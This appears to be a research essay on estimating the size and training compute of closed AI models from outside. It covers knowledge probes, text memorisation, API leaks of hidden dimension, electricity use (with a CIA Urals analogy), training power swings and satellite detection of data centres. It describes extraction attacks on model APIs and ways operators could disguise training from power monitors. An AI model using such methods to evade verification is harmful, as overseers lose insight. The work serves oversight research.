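Exam results are a poor guide to size because developers keep improving the reasoning of models with the same number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that open-weight models of a given size gained about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, looked for knowledge that better training could not fit into fewer parameters, and chose rare facts.

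A model that knows a great many obscure facts, such as the years in which minor museums opened, has to be large, because it must store each fact and cannot work it out from a rule as it can a sum. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about nine bits (since 2⁹ is 512), however good the network's design. Experiments that Li cites put the storage capacity of language models at two to four bits per parameter, so each such year uses the equivalent of at least two to five parameters. A model that doesn't know these facts may still be large, because it may never have seen them in training.

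Li first published the method in April 2026 and later revised it. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, which Li set by trying the questions on six reference models of increasing size. Many of the harder ones ask when an institution was founded, or ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors. After dropping 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

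accuracy ≈ 0.159 × log₁₀(total parameters) + constant

Among the open models, every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the test score, and size accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). To estimate the size of a closed model, one gives it the same test and finds the size that matches its score on the line fitted to the open models. Li checked this method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90 per cent interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it.

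The interval is wide because small differences in score correspond to large differences in size. An eight-point difference in accuracy, which a developer's choice of data could easily produce, corresponds to a 3.2-fold difference in size. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B scored like a model with 490 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, scored like one with 18 billion.

Li tested the premise that facts are hard to compress by comparing old and new models. If developers had become better at fitting facts into a model as quickly as they did with reasoning, scores at a given size would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

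The method estimates total parameters, whereas speed depends more on the active ones. Among the 41 calibration models that use only some of their parameters at a time, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in recall and active parameters explained 41 per cent. One possible explanation is that training spreads facts over all the blocks of the network, so a model can draw on every block over a long test even though each token passes through only a few. But the gap may be smaller than it looks. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out that most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, which limits how much of the variation they can explain. In the first version of Li's data, the typical error was only about 13 per cent larger with active parameters than with total ones.

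Refusals are a bigger problem because Li's scoring gives a model that declines to answer the same zero as one that gets the answer wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of the questions in the fifth tier and scored 51.1 per cent overall, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15 per cent and scored 72.6 per cent overall. Anthropic is much more likely to have trained the newer model to decline when unsure than to have shrunk it by a factor of more than 20, as the line would imply. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse a lot as lower bounds. These include the estimate of 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8, down from about 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6.

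Estimates for closed models also depend heavily on how the test is scored. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. It deducted points for wrong answers, and according to the paper, a model's score in a tier could fall below zero. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the code and found that it rounded negative scores up to zero, which favored small models because they guess more when they don't know the answer. They also found 131 questions that were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They offered this as evidence that the method was unreliable, not as a better estimate.

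Li replied under the post with results for different combinations of scoring rules and calibration models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper does not deduct points for wrong answers and estimates GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That interval is based on how widely the open models scatter around a single line, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which scoring rule to use.

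A rule that fits open models well may still give the wrong sizes for closed ones. Sturb and LawrenceC tried a smaller deduction, which fitted the open models better than Li's original rule but gave sizes for the closed models that they thought were too low. Li also had only two or three open models above 1 trillion parameters to calibrate against, and the leading closed models are probably in that range. The test is much better evidence that GPT-5.5 has trillions of parameters, or that it is larger than GPT-5.4, than it is of any exact parameter count.

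### Completing famous texts

A drawback of testing models on obscure facts is that one developer may have trained on them while another did not. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead uses texts that appear many times in practically every developer's training data, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Differences in how well models can continue these texts should then come mostly from size.

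Nikolić took short fragments from random places in 37 such texts, and in four obscure ones for comparison, and asked each model for the next word. With 100 fragments of each of six lengths per text, and five wordings of the request, this took 123,000 prompts per model. Those prompts total only a few million tokens, which cost very little. The models largely agreed on which of the famous texts were easiest, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, as one would expect if they had all seen much the same material. For the obscure texts, the correlation was 0.43.

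Nikolić reduced each model's results to a single score and fitted a curve relating score to size for 19 open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, all of which use every parameter for each token. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, the curve predicted its size to within a factor of two every time. For other designs, the method gives only a lower bound, which is the higher of half the predicted size and the size of the largest of the 19 models that the target model clearly outperforms.

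On 16 open-weight models that use only part of their parameters at a time, the bound never exceeded the true size. It was 151 billion parameters for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion, and only 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion. The bound rests on the theory that such a model cannot store more information than a model of the same total size that uses every parameter. But the curve put WizardLM-2 at 302 billion, and the bound fell below the true size only because that estimate was halved. The 16 results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that the bound holds for a closed model.

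Nikolić applied this method to 21 closed models and estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each have at least 405 billion. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have the same lower bound, 111 billion. Nikolić infers that OpenAI may have stopped enlarging its models and improved them in other ways, but the bounds are too imprecise to support this. In the test on open models, the bound was anywhere from 11 to 86 per cent of the true size, so a model with a bound of 111 billion could have 130 billion parameters or a trillion. Li's revised estimates are 2.2 trillion for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 trillion for GPT-5.4.

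Three methods have been used to estimate the size of GPT-4o. Erdil's estimate from price and speed was 200 billion parameters, and Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion. GPT-4o's score of 65.4 per cent on Li's test corresponds to roughly 400 billion, with an interval from about 120 billion to 1.3 trillion. These results are compatible, but the ranges are so wide that almost any results would be. Two of the methods are much further apart on OpenAI's small "mini" model, for which Nikolić's bound is 12 billion and the first version of Li's paper gave 137 billion.

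A developer could deliberately defeat either memory test. It could make a model look smaller than it is by training it to decline obscure questions or forget the classics, or make it look larger by letting it look up facts while answering. Nikolić's method also requires switching off step-by-step reasoning, which ruled out Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series.

### Dimensions leaked through the interface

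In 2024, two teams, led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson, independently showed how to measure a language model's width, or hidden dimension, through its programming interface. The width is the length of the internal list of numbers that the model multiplies by a fixed table, in its last step, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the model produces 128,000 scores for each prompt, but every list of scores is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of the table. Someone who collects the lists for more than 4,096 prompts and counts how many are linearly independent gets the width.

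Companies did not provide complete lists of scores, but some interfaces let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token and see how the probabilities changed. By doing this repeatedly, the researchers could reconstruct the list. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most providers then restricted these functions, apparently in response.

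A model's parameter count depends on its number of layers as well as its width. In a network like Meta's Llama 3, the number of parameters in each layer is about 13 times the square of the width. At a width of 4,096, 32 layers have about 7 billion parameters, and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back add another billion. Doubling the number of layers at the same width would bring the total to about 15 billion.

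Ellis and colleagues tried to recover both quantities under the new restrictions. Their method, NightVision, needs only the probability of each token the model writes and the model's response time. They send strange prompts, such as mixtures of Arabic, Braille and emoji, which scatter the model's output over its vocabulary. They repeat each prompt up to a million times, until they have the probabilities of the same set of tokens under thousands of prompts, and then count the independent lists as before. To estimate the number of layers, they measure how response time grows with prompt length and compare that growth with that of open-weight models.

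On 32 open-weight models, Ellis and colleagues estimated the width with an average error of 23 per cent. For the larger models, the average error in the parameter count was about 65 per cent. The largest model had only 30 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test the timing method under varied serving conditions like those of a commercial provider. The method typically takes around 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 attack. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost $2 million. A state could easily afford this, but a provider would probably notice a customer that sent billions of nonsensical requests. The US government sponsored at least part of the research.

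### What executives have said

Sometimes a person who knows a model's size states it publicly. In November 2025 Elon Musk told an investment conference that xAI's next model, Grok 5, would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, as IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That implies 3 trillion for each of the older models, while Li's revised estimates are 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4. Musk has also reportedly said that Grok 4.20 has 500 billion parameters, and Li estimates 689 billion. All three estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of Musk's figures.

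This comes closest to testing the knowledge probes on closed models, and they do fairly well. But the sample is only three models from one company, and a chief executive addressing investors has reason to prefer large round numbers. Someone would have to count the parameters in the published weights to settle the question. Musk's reported guesses of about 1 trillion parameters for Claude Sonnet and 5 trillion for Claude Opus deserve less trust, since he presumably has no better access to Anthropic's models than other outsiders do.

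| Method | What it measures | Error | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and speed (Erdil) | Mostly active parameters; total parameters matter too when the chips handle many requests at once | A factor of two or more | Unknown chips, number formats and profit margins |
| Rare facts (Li) | Total parameters | About a factor of three either way on open models, and more on closed ones because the scoring rule matters | Refusals; looking facts up; unusual training data |
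| Famous texts (Nikolić) | Lower bound on total parameters | Bounds between 11 and 86 per cent of the true size in 16 open models | Forgetting or refusing the texts; reasoning that users cannot switch off |
| 2024 attacks on the interface | Width only | Small | Restrictions that most providers have since introduced |
| NightVision (Ellis and colleagues) | Width, layers and total parameters | 23 per cent for width and about 65 per cent for parameters, on models up to 30 billion | Hiding token probabilities; disguising response times |
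| Executives' remarks | Whatever the speaker chooses to disclose | Unknown | Silence, exaggeration |

If a government wanted to keep the size of commercial models secret, forbidding companies to publish it would not be enough. Companies could withdraw the functions that leaked the width because few customers depended on them, but they cannot sell access to a model without revealing its price, speed and answers. They could make this evidence less informative by changing how the model responds.

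### From size to training compute

An exact parameter count would still not be enough to calculate the training compute. The rule of six also requires the number of training tokens, which none of these methods measures, and it uses the active parameters rather than the total. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters in total and was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, as DeepSeek-V3 was. If 5 per cent of the parameters are active, the training compute is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If 10 per cent are active, it is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is four times as much because the number of tokens doubles along with the active parameters.

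If the number of training tokens per parameter is held fixed, an estimate of model size that is wrong by a factor of three makes the compute estimate wrong by a factor of nine. The developer might also have used 20 tokens per parameter or 2,000, a hundredfold difference in compute for a model of the same size. Outside estimates of compute can therefore be off by a factor of 30.

Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, makes it harder to infer training compute from a model's size. Erdil points out that it lets a developer put more compute into each training token without making the model larger. Suppose a teacher model with 1 trillion active parameters wrote all 10 trillion training tokens for a model with 100 billion. Generating the tokens would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to train the smaller model on them. An outsider who knew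 the smaller model's exact size and number of training tokens would still miss most of the compute used to produce it.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. If the same 100-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of practice attempts, the generation alone takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model's parameter count does not change. The developer chooses the number and length of the attempts, and a customer cannot count them.

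Almost all of these methods also need a model that the public can use. Erdil thinks it likely that OpenAI and Anthropic trained GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly on the output of larger models, and measuring the smaller models reveals little about the larger ones. Outsiders can't query a company's internal model or see a price for it, and the same would be true of a model that a state trained for its own use. Unless someone leaked the details, outsiders would have to estimate such a model's size starting from the chips and electricity used to train it.

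## What electricity use reveals, from Soviet uranium plants to AI training

A state can hide a model from customers, but it still has to power the chips that train it. Intelligence analysts have used electricity consumption to estimate secret production before. In the 1950s the CIA could not inspect the plants where the Soviet Union made bomb material, so it tried to estimate their output by working out how much power they used.

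The method works wherever a plant's output is proportional to the electricity it uses:

output = power × time ÷ electricity per unit of output

An analyst who knows how much electricity a plant uses per unit of output can estimate its production from its power use. Uranium enrichment by gaseous diffusion is a good example. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. A diffusion plant concentrates it by pumping uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which let slightly more of the lighter uranium-235 through. The compressors that push the gas run day and night and use most of the plant's electricity, so a plant that does twice as much separation draws roughly twice the power.

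### A censored photograph of the Urals grid

Henry Lowenhaupt's article *The Decryption of a Picture*, which the CIA kept secret until 1994, describes how the agency applied this reasoning to the Urals. The region had a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, and a third atomic site near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose the CIA did not know. The Soviet government classified information about electricity in the Urals, and censors checked every article on the subject. The CIA had only two serious accounts of the whole power network, both written for the German general staff in 1944.

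Charles Reeves, who had once controlled power flows around Boston for an electricity company, was assigned to find out how much power reached the three sites. Meanwhile, CIA economists estimated how much electricity the region generated and subtracted what towns and ordinary industry would use. Subtraction works badly when the remainder is small compared with the total. American photo-interpreters later estimated that the Urals had 6,500 megawatts (MW) of generating capacity, and a 5 per cent error in that total would be 325 MW, more than a plutonium site might use. Managers doubted that either method would be reliable.

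In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine, of the dispatching office in Sverdlovsk where engineers ran the Urals network. A board on the office wall appeared to be a diagram of the region's power stations, lines and substations. Someone had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges.

Reeves had never seen a Russian dispatching office, and he knew of nobody in America or Britain who could read the symbols. Over several days he and Lowenhaupt turned the puzzle into separate questions:

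- Did the board cover only the Sverdlovsk area, or most of the Urals?
- Did it include only the main lines, at 220 and 110 kilovolts, or smaller ones too?
- Was north at the left, or was the layout as scrambled as it looked?
- Did the dots on the smaller panels stand for switches or transformers, and did those on the larger panels stand for generators?

The method depended on what the dots represented. The analysts could estimate the power passing through a large substation directly if the dots were transformers, but if the dots were switches, they would have to calculate it from the lines and the power stations that fed them.

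Reeves eventually recognised one panel as the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm, because its lines connected as they did in a diagram he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications had reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from a power station near Chelyabinsk. He could follow these lines from panel to panel on the board. The panel for the Chelyabinsk station had eight generator symbols, and a British delegation had counted eight generators there in 1957. Another panel had five, which matched a second station the delegation had visited. South was therefore to the right, and the board covered the main lines of the whole region.

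Reeves took three more months to understand the picture in detail and another two to work out its implications. He later recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports of delegation visits, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He also had pictures from cameras on balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union.

Much of this evidence was harmless on its own. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals mentioned that the first 220-kilovolt line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. A balloon photograph then proved that the line bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, which meant that the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed only to supply the two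 atomic sites.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 per cent, over seven 110-kilovolt and three 220-kilovolt lines. He estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30 per cent, for Kyshtym and up to 100 MW for the third site. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura. After studying the photographs, the CIA judged that his estimate for the enrichment plant was only about 10 per cent too high, which would put the true value near 910 MW.

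This check was itself an American estimate, since nobody had a Soviet meter reading. Cloud hid Kyshtym, so the figure for the plutonium site there went unconfirmed. That figure was also less useful, because a reactor's plutonium output depends on the heat it generates, which is only loosely related to the electricity its pumps use. Still, Reeves had come close to a figure the CIA could use to estimate uranium production, even though the Soviet Union kept its production figures highly secret. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a former chief engineer at the plutonium complex who recalled that only its director knew the production plans.

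Power was a much poorer guide to a site's purpose. Reeves could give a power figure for the site at Nizhnyaya Tura without knowing what it was for, and the CIA learned only later that it made and stored nuclear weapons. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) responds to a request to look south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that might explain the large power supply there. The interpreters found none in the cloud-free areas. They were also working from generating capacity, the most that power stations can supply, and some of it may have been spare.

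To estimate a plant's total output, analysts also needed to know how long it had been running. Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes a U-2 flight in August 1957 over an atomic site near Tomsk, in Siberia. The CIA already suspected that the site enriched uranium, because American laboratories had found traces of slightly enriched uranium on the fur hat of someone who had recently lived in the city. The photographs confirmed this and showed the plant's size, but analysts could not tell from them how long it had been operating. They got most of the dates the next spring from a defector who had served in a construction brigade there.

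### Oak Ridge and the secrecy of power figures

The American plant that Lowenhaupt used for comparison, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, drew about 2,000 MW, twice Reeves's figure for Verkh-Neyvinsk. Reed calculates in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* that the whole complex averaged only 269 MW in its peak wartime month, August 1945, or about 0.9 per cent of US generation. Kenneth Nichols, an Army engineer who helped run the bomb project, had claimed one-seventh. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the complex's share of the regional utility's capacity, which was about one-eighth. Most of the wartime electricity went to separating uranium with magnets, so the ratio of electricity to output for gaseous diffusion would not have applied.

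*Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2002), from the U.S. Department of Energy, shows that the United States classified some nuclear power figures. Restricted Data is the US legal category for nuclear-weapon information that is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, and the document lists decisions to release such information. The clearest entries concern reactors that made plutonium, where "power" means heat. A reactor makes very roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so a 2,000 MW reactor makes about two kilograms a day. The government released the heat output of one new reactor in 1959 and nominal figures for most of the others in 1968. In 1965, it released the new reactor's operating power together with the plutonium production that could be calculated from it, so officials evidently understood that publishing either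 figure would reveal the other.

In 1966 the government announced that it would no longer classify the output of its uranium diffusion plants from 1967 onwards, and in 1973 it released the earlier output figures. It declassified the power levels of individual stages inside the plants only in 1985, and only for the period after September 1980. It kept older figures classified, partly "to protect certain enriched uranium stockpile quantities". The list has no entry for the total electricity use of a diffusion plant. The government may never have classified that figure, or may have kept it secret. The compilers may also have missed a decision to release it, since the foreword says the list may be incomplete.

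One table in the list, which the government released in 1972, gives enough information to calculate the electricity needed per unit of output. It describes a hypothetical American diffusion plant with 1,180 stages and a capacity of 8.75 million separative work units a year. A separative work unit is the standard measure of enrichment effort. The stages' shaft power totals about 2,450 MW, which works out to about 2,450 kilowatt-hours per unit. At that rate, 1,000 MW would produce about 3.6 million units a year. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes roughly 200 units, so that would be enough for about 18 tonnes a year.

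But the CIA could not assume that Soviet plants were as efficient as American ones. Lowenhaupt points out that Soviet engineers had designed their plants from scratch. If those plants needed 50 per cent more electricity per unit, the same 1,000 MW would have made only 12 tonnes. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began to install gas centrifuges at Verkh-Neyvinsk. Centrifuges do the same work with a few per cent of the electricity, so an analyst who missed the change and kept using the old ratio would have badly underestimated production.

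### From megawatts to FLOP

For an AI site, the output to estimate is training compute. Different chips run at different speeds, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, each of which has the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. An analyst first works out how many of them a site can power:

number of H100-equivalents = facility power ÷ power per H100-equivalent

Multiplying that number by chip speed, utilisation and time gives the training compute, as for any known cluster.

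An actual H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts in all, but newer chips do more computing per watt, so one kilowatt per H100-equivalent is a reasonable round figure for a recent site. A facility power of 10 MW then supports about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Over 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they can perform:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about ten times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and close to the highest outside estimate for GPT-4. The result grows in proportion to power:

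| Facility power | H100-equivalents | Training compute in 100 days | Time needed for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 293 days |
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days |
| 1,000 MW (1 gigawatt) | 1 million | 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 days |

These are realistic maximums for a site that does nothing else, and a strict upper bound is higher. At 100 per cent utilisation in the faster 8-bit format, the 10 MW site could reach 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times its realistic maximum. More efficient chips would raise the limit further. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives such an upper bound from a record of a site's power, for inspectors who suspect the operator of hiding computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, warn that total energy puts only a weak limit on compute when the operator is trying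 to deceive.

Even a loose bound on compute can be useful. If a state learned that a rival's only large site drew 10 MW, it could rule out a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP there within 100 days. It could do this without access to the model, even if the model had never left the site.

### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

A diffusion plant only enriches uranium, but an AI site can train a model, run experiments and answer customers' questions, and it can switch the same chips between these jobs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that training takes about three times as much energy per token as running the model. But an outsider who sees only the site's electricity use doesn't know how many tokens it processed. The same energy could train a model on one trillion tokens or run it on about three trillion.

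Unlike training compute, uranium also accumulates. A state can combine the output of two plants, or of two years, into one stockpile, but it cannot combine 50 models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each into the model that a single run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have produced. Total electricity use is the same either way, so an observer who knows only that total cannot tell whether a site trained one large model or many small ones, and could overestimate the compute used for its largest model. If a run is spread over several sites, an observer who measures only one of them could underestimate the compute used.

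The CIA could assume that all the uranium in the Urals belonged to the Soviet government. But a data centre's owner may rent its chips to several developers, so analysts cannot tell from the electricity bill whose model is running.

The biggest difference is that a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium is about equally useful in any country's bomb, whereas the usefulness of a FLOP depends on the developer's methods. If a rival had an advantage as large as the 50-fold saving that Magic reported, its 10 MW site could do the work of a 500 MW site elsewhere. An analyst who judged that site by its electricity use would make the same mistake as one who applied the diffusion ratio to a centrifuge plant, and would be less likely to notice, because better software does not change how the building looks.

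### Power swings in synchronised training

A site's power use also varies from second to second, and the pattern may help with the first of these problems, telling training from other work. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) describes this variation using data from a large training job. Most of the paper's contributors were at Microsoft, with others at OpenAI and Nvidia, and they were concerned about the safety of the grid.

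In a large training run, thousands of chips hold copies or parts of the same model. Each group of chips works on its own share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange results so that every copy gets the same update before the next step. They draw close to their maximum power while calculating and may fall close to idle power while communicating. Because they all have to wait for the slowest chip, their power use rises and falls together. The cycle can repeat about once a second, or take tens of seconds in some jobs. Power use also dips when the chips pause to save a copy of the model.

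The swings are large because the chips work in lockstep. Suppose 10,000 chips each vary by 500 watts. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically varies by 500 × √10,000 watts, or 0.05 MW. If they vary together, the total swings by 5 MW. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* shows the difference in two charts of power use across a cluster. Traditional data-centre work produces a random pattern, while training produces solid bands because every chip changes state at once.

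At real sites the swings can be much larger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes Meta's report that training its largest Llama 3.1 model caused fluctuations of tens of megawatts. Choukse and colleagues warn of swings of hundreds of megawatts. They found that most of the variation occurs at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second, a range that overlaps with the natural frequencies of long transmission lines and neighbouring generators. A load that varies at one of these frequencies can build up a dangerous oscillation. In January 2019 a faulty generating unit in Florida set off grid oscillations with a swing of about 200 megawatts, which stopped only when the unit's operators took it out of service.

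### Could an observer recognise training?

Serving customers should produce a less regular pattern of power use than training, because requests arrive and finish at different times. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether they could distinguish the two using a meter on a site's main supply. They simulated a data centre in which one large job, either training or serving, used 90 per cent of the peak power and smaller jobs used the rest. The training cycle repeated about once a second, but its frequency drifted as chips slowed down or warmed up, so they used a technique from passive sonar that tracks a signal as its frequency changes.

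The tracker detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms at 1 per cent of the sites whose large job was serving customers. A simpler test for a fixed frequency did almost as well when the cycle was perfectly steady, but its detection rate fell to 59 per cent when the cycle drifted slightly and to 23 per cent when it drifted more. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who disguised the cycle. The most effective disguise hid 13 per cent of day-long runs, but in small-scale training it nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

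All of this comes from simulated data. The training data comes from an earlier model that has some support from published measurements, but its creators could not test it quantitatively because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. The team built the serving simulation itself and has not checked it against real measurements. A detection would show only that the site was running something with a regular cycle. Processing questions in large batches could also produce a cycle, as could some scientific computing. On a single Nvidia A100, the chip's power controller produced one that repeated about 0.3 to 0.45 times a second. The tracker does not measure the size of a detected run or identify its owner.

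In the simulation, the meter also had to take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 per cent. Choukse and colleagues report that utilities compare planned with actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A 15-minute average smooths out the swings because it covers about 900 cycles. An ordinary billing record would therefore reveal a site's size but not this sign of training.

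The site's operator and its electricity supplier are best placed to install a fast enough meter. A government could require one at home and might hack into the supplier's systems abroad. NVIDIA notes that sudden changes in power use can cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers on the grid, so a foreign agent with a recorder nearby might also detect them. But the agent would have to separate the site's signal from everything else on the network, while the simulated meter was on the site's own supply.

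### Smoothing, batteries and on-site power stations

Operators have strong reasons to remove the swings even if they don't care about secrecy. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to do it. Software can give the chips meaningless calculations whenever their real work pauses, which slowed training by less than 5 per cent in the team's tests. Some newer Nvidia chips can enforce a minimum power level. With the minimum at 90 per cent of the chip's rated power, a simulation of a real training job used 10.5 per cent more energy. Batteries or capacitors in each rack can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they calculate, which wastes much less electricity but costs more to install. The team recommends combining rack storage with one of the other methods.

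Smoothing is spreading for these practical reasons. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster whose software continuously smooths the load. An outside meter can detect less as such systems improve. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but they acknowledge that such storage would erase the pattern from the main supply. An inspector could still find the pattern by metering the storage itself, or the supply between the storage and the chips, but a spy outside the fence could not.

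None of these methods hides the site's average power. Artificial calculations and minimum power levels increase it, so an analyst who converted megawatts to FLOP would somewhat overestimate the training compute. Batteries that cycle every second leave the average almost unchanged. Smoothing would therefore do little to help a state hide the scale of its training, although it might hide the fact that training was under way.

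Generating electricity on site would hide more, because no outside utility would have a bill or meter reading. The operator would still need to smooth its power demand, since rapid swings are harder on a small isolated system than on a large grid. It would also have to hide the power station. Dedicated power stations did not conceal the Soviet plants' consumption, which Reeves estimated from the generators he counted, nine at the station that supplied Verkh-Neyvinsk and seven at the one that supplied Kyshtym. An analyst today could start by counting gas turbines in satellite photographs.

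## How training sites are found, and how they could be hidden

In spring 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight over Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, showed 35 gas turbines. The owner, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. xAI began dismantling the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

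Epoch AI investigates AI sites around the world in this way and publishes the results. Its database lists 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 GW. Most of the evidence is public, so a foreign intelligence service could probably find out at least as much.

### From a tip to an address

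Epoch AI's researchers usually start from a tip. Their *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases among their sources. They learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. Once they knew the county, they searched satellite images of it for freshly cleared land, found large buildings there, and recognised them because they resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. While looking in an Ohio business park for part of Meta's Prometheus project, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

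From above, a data centre is a big flat-roofed box, much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch tells them apart by three features that usually occur together:

- Cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables.

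Each of these signs has exceptions. Substations in China are often indoors, as are some in the United Arab Emirates. Meta put part of Prometheus in weatherproof tents, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

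Satellite images also show when a site was built. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent pictures with ten-metre pixels, which are sharp enough to show when a company clears land or finishes a roof. Analysts need pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, which a government can easily afford.

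Permit applications contain details that photographs don't show. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number and capacity of the generators. It may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Operators often buy enough backup capacity to cover a site's peak demand, so the generators' total capacity roughly indicates how much power the site uses at its peak. This estimate is less reliable for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have far less backup than they would need to run at full power.

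### From fans to megawatts and chips

Epoch estimates power mainly from the cooling equipment. Chips turn practically all their electricity into heat, and the operator has to remove it as fast as the chips produce it. Epoch's staff compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. They then calculate:

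IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak overhead ratio

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The peak overhead ratio is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch normally assumes a ratio of 1.2 for big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

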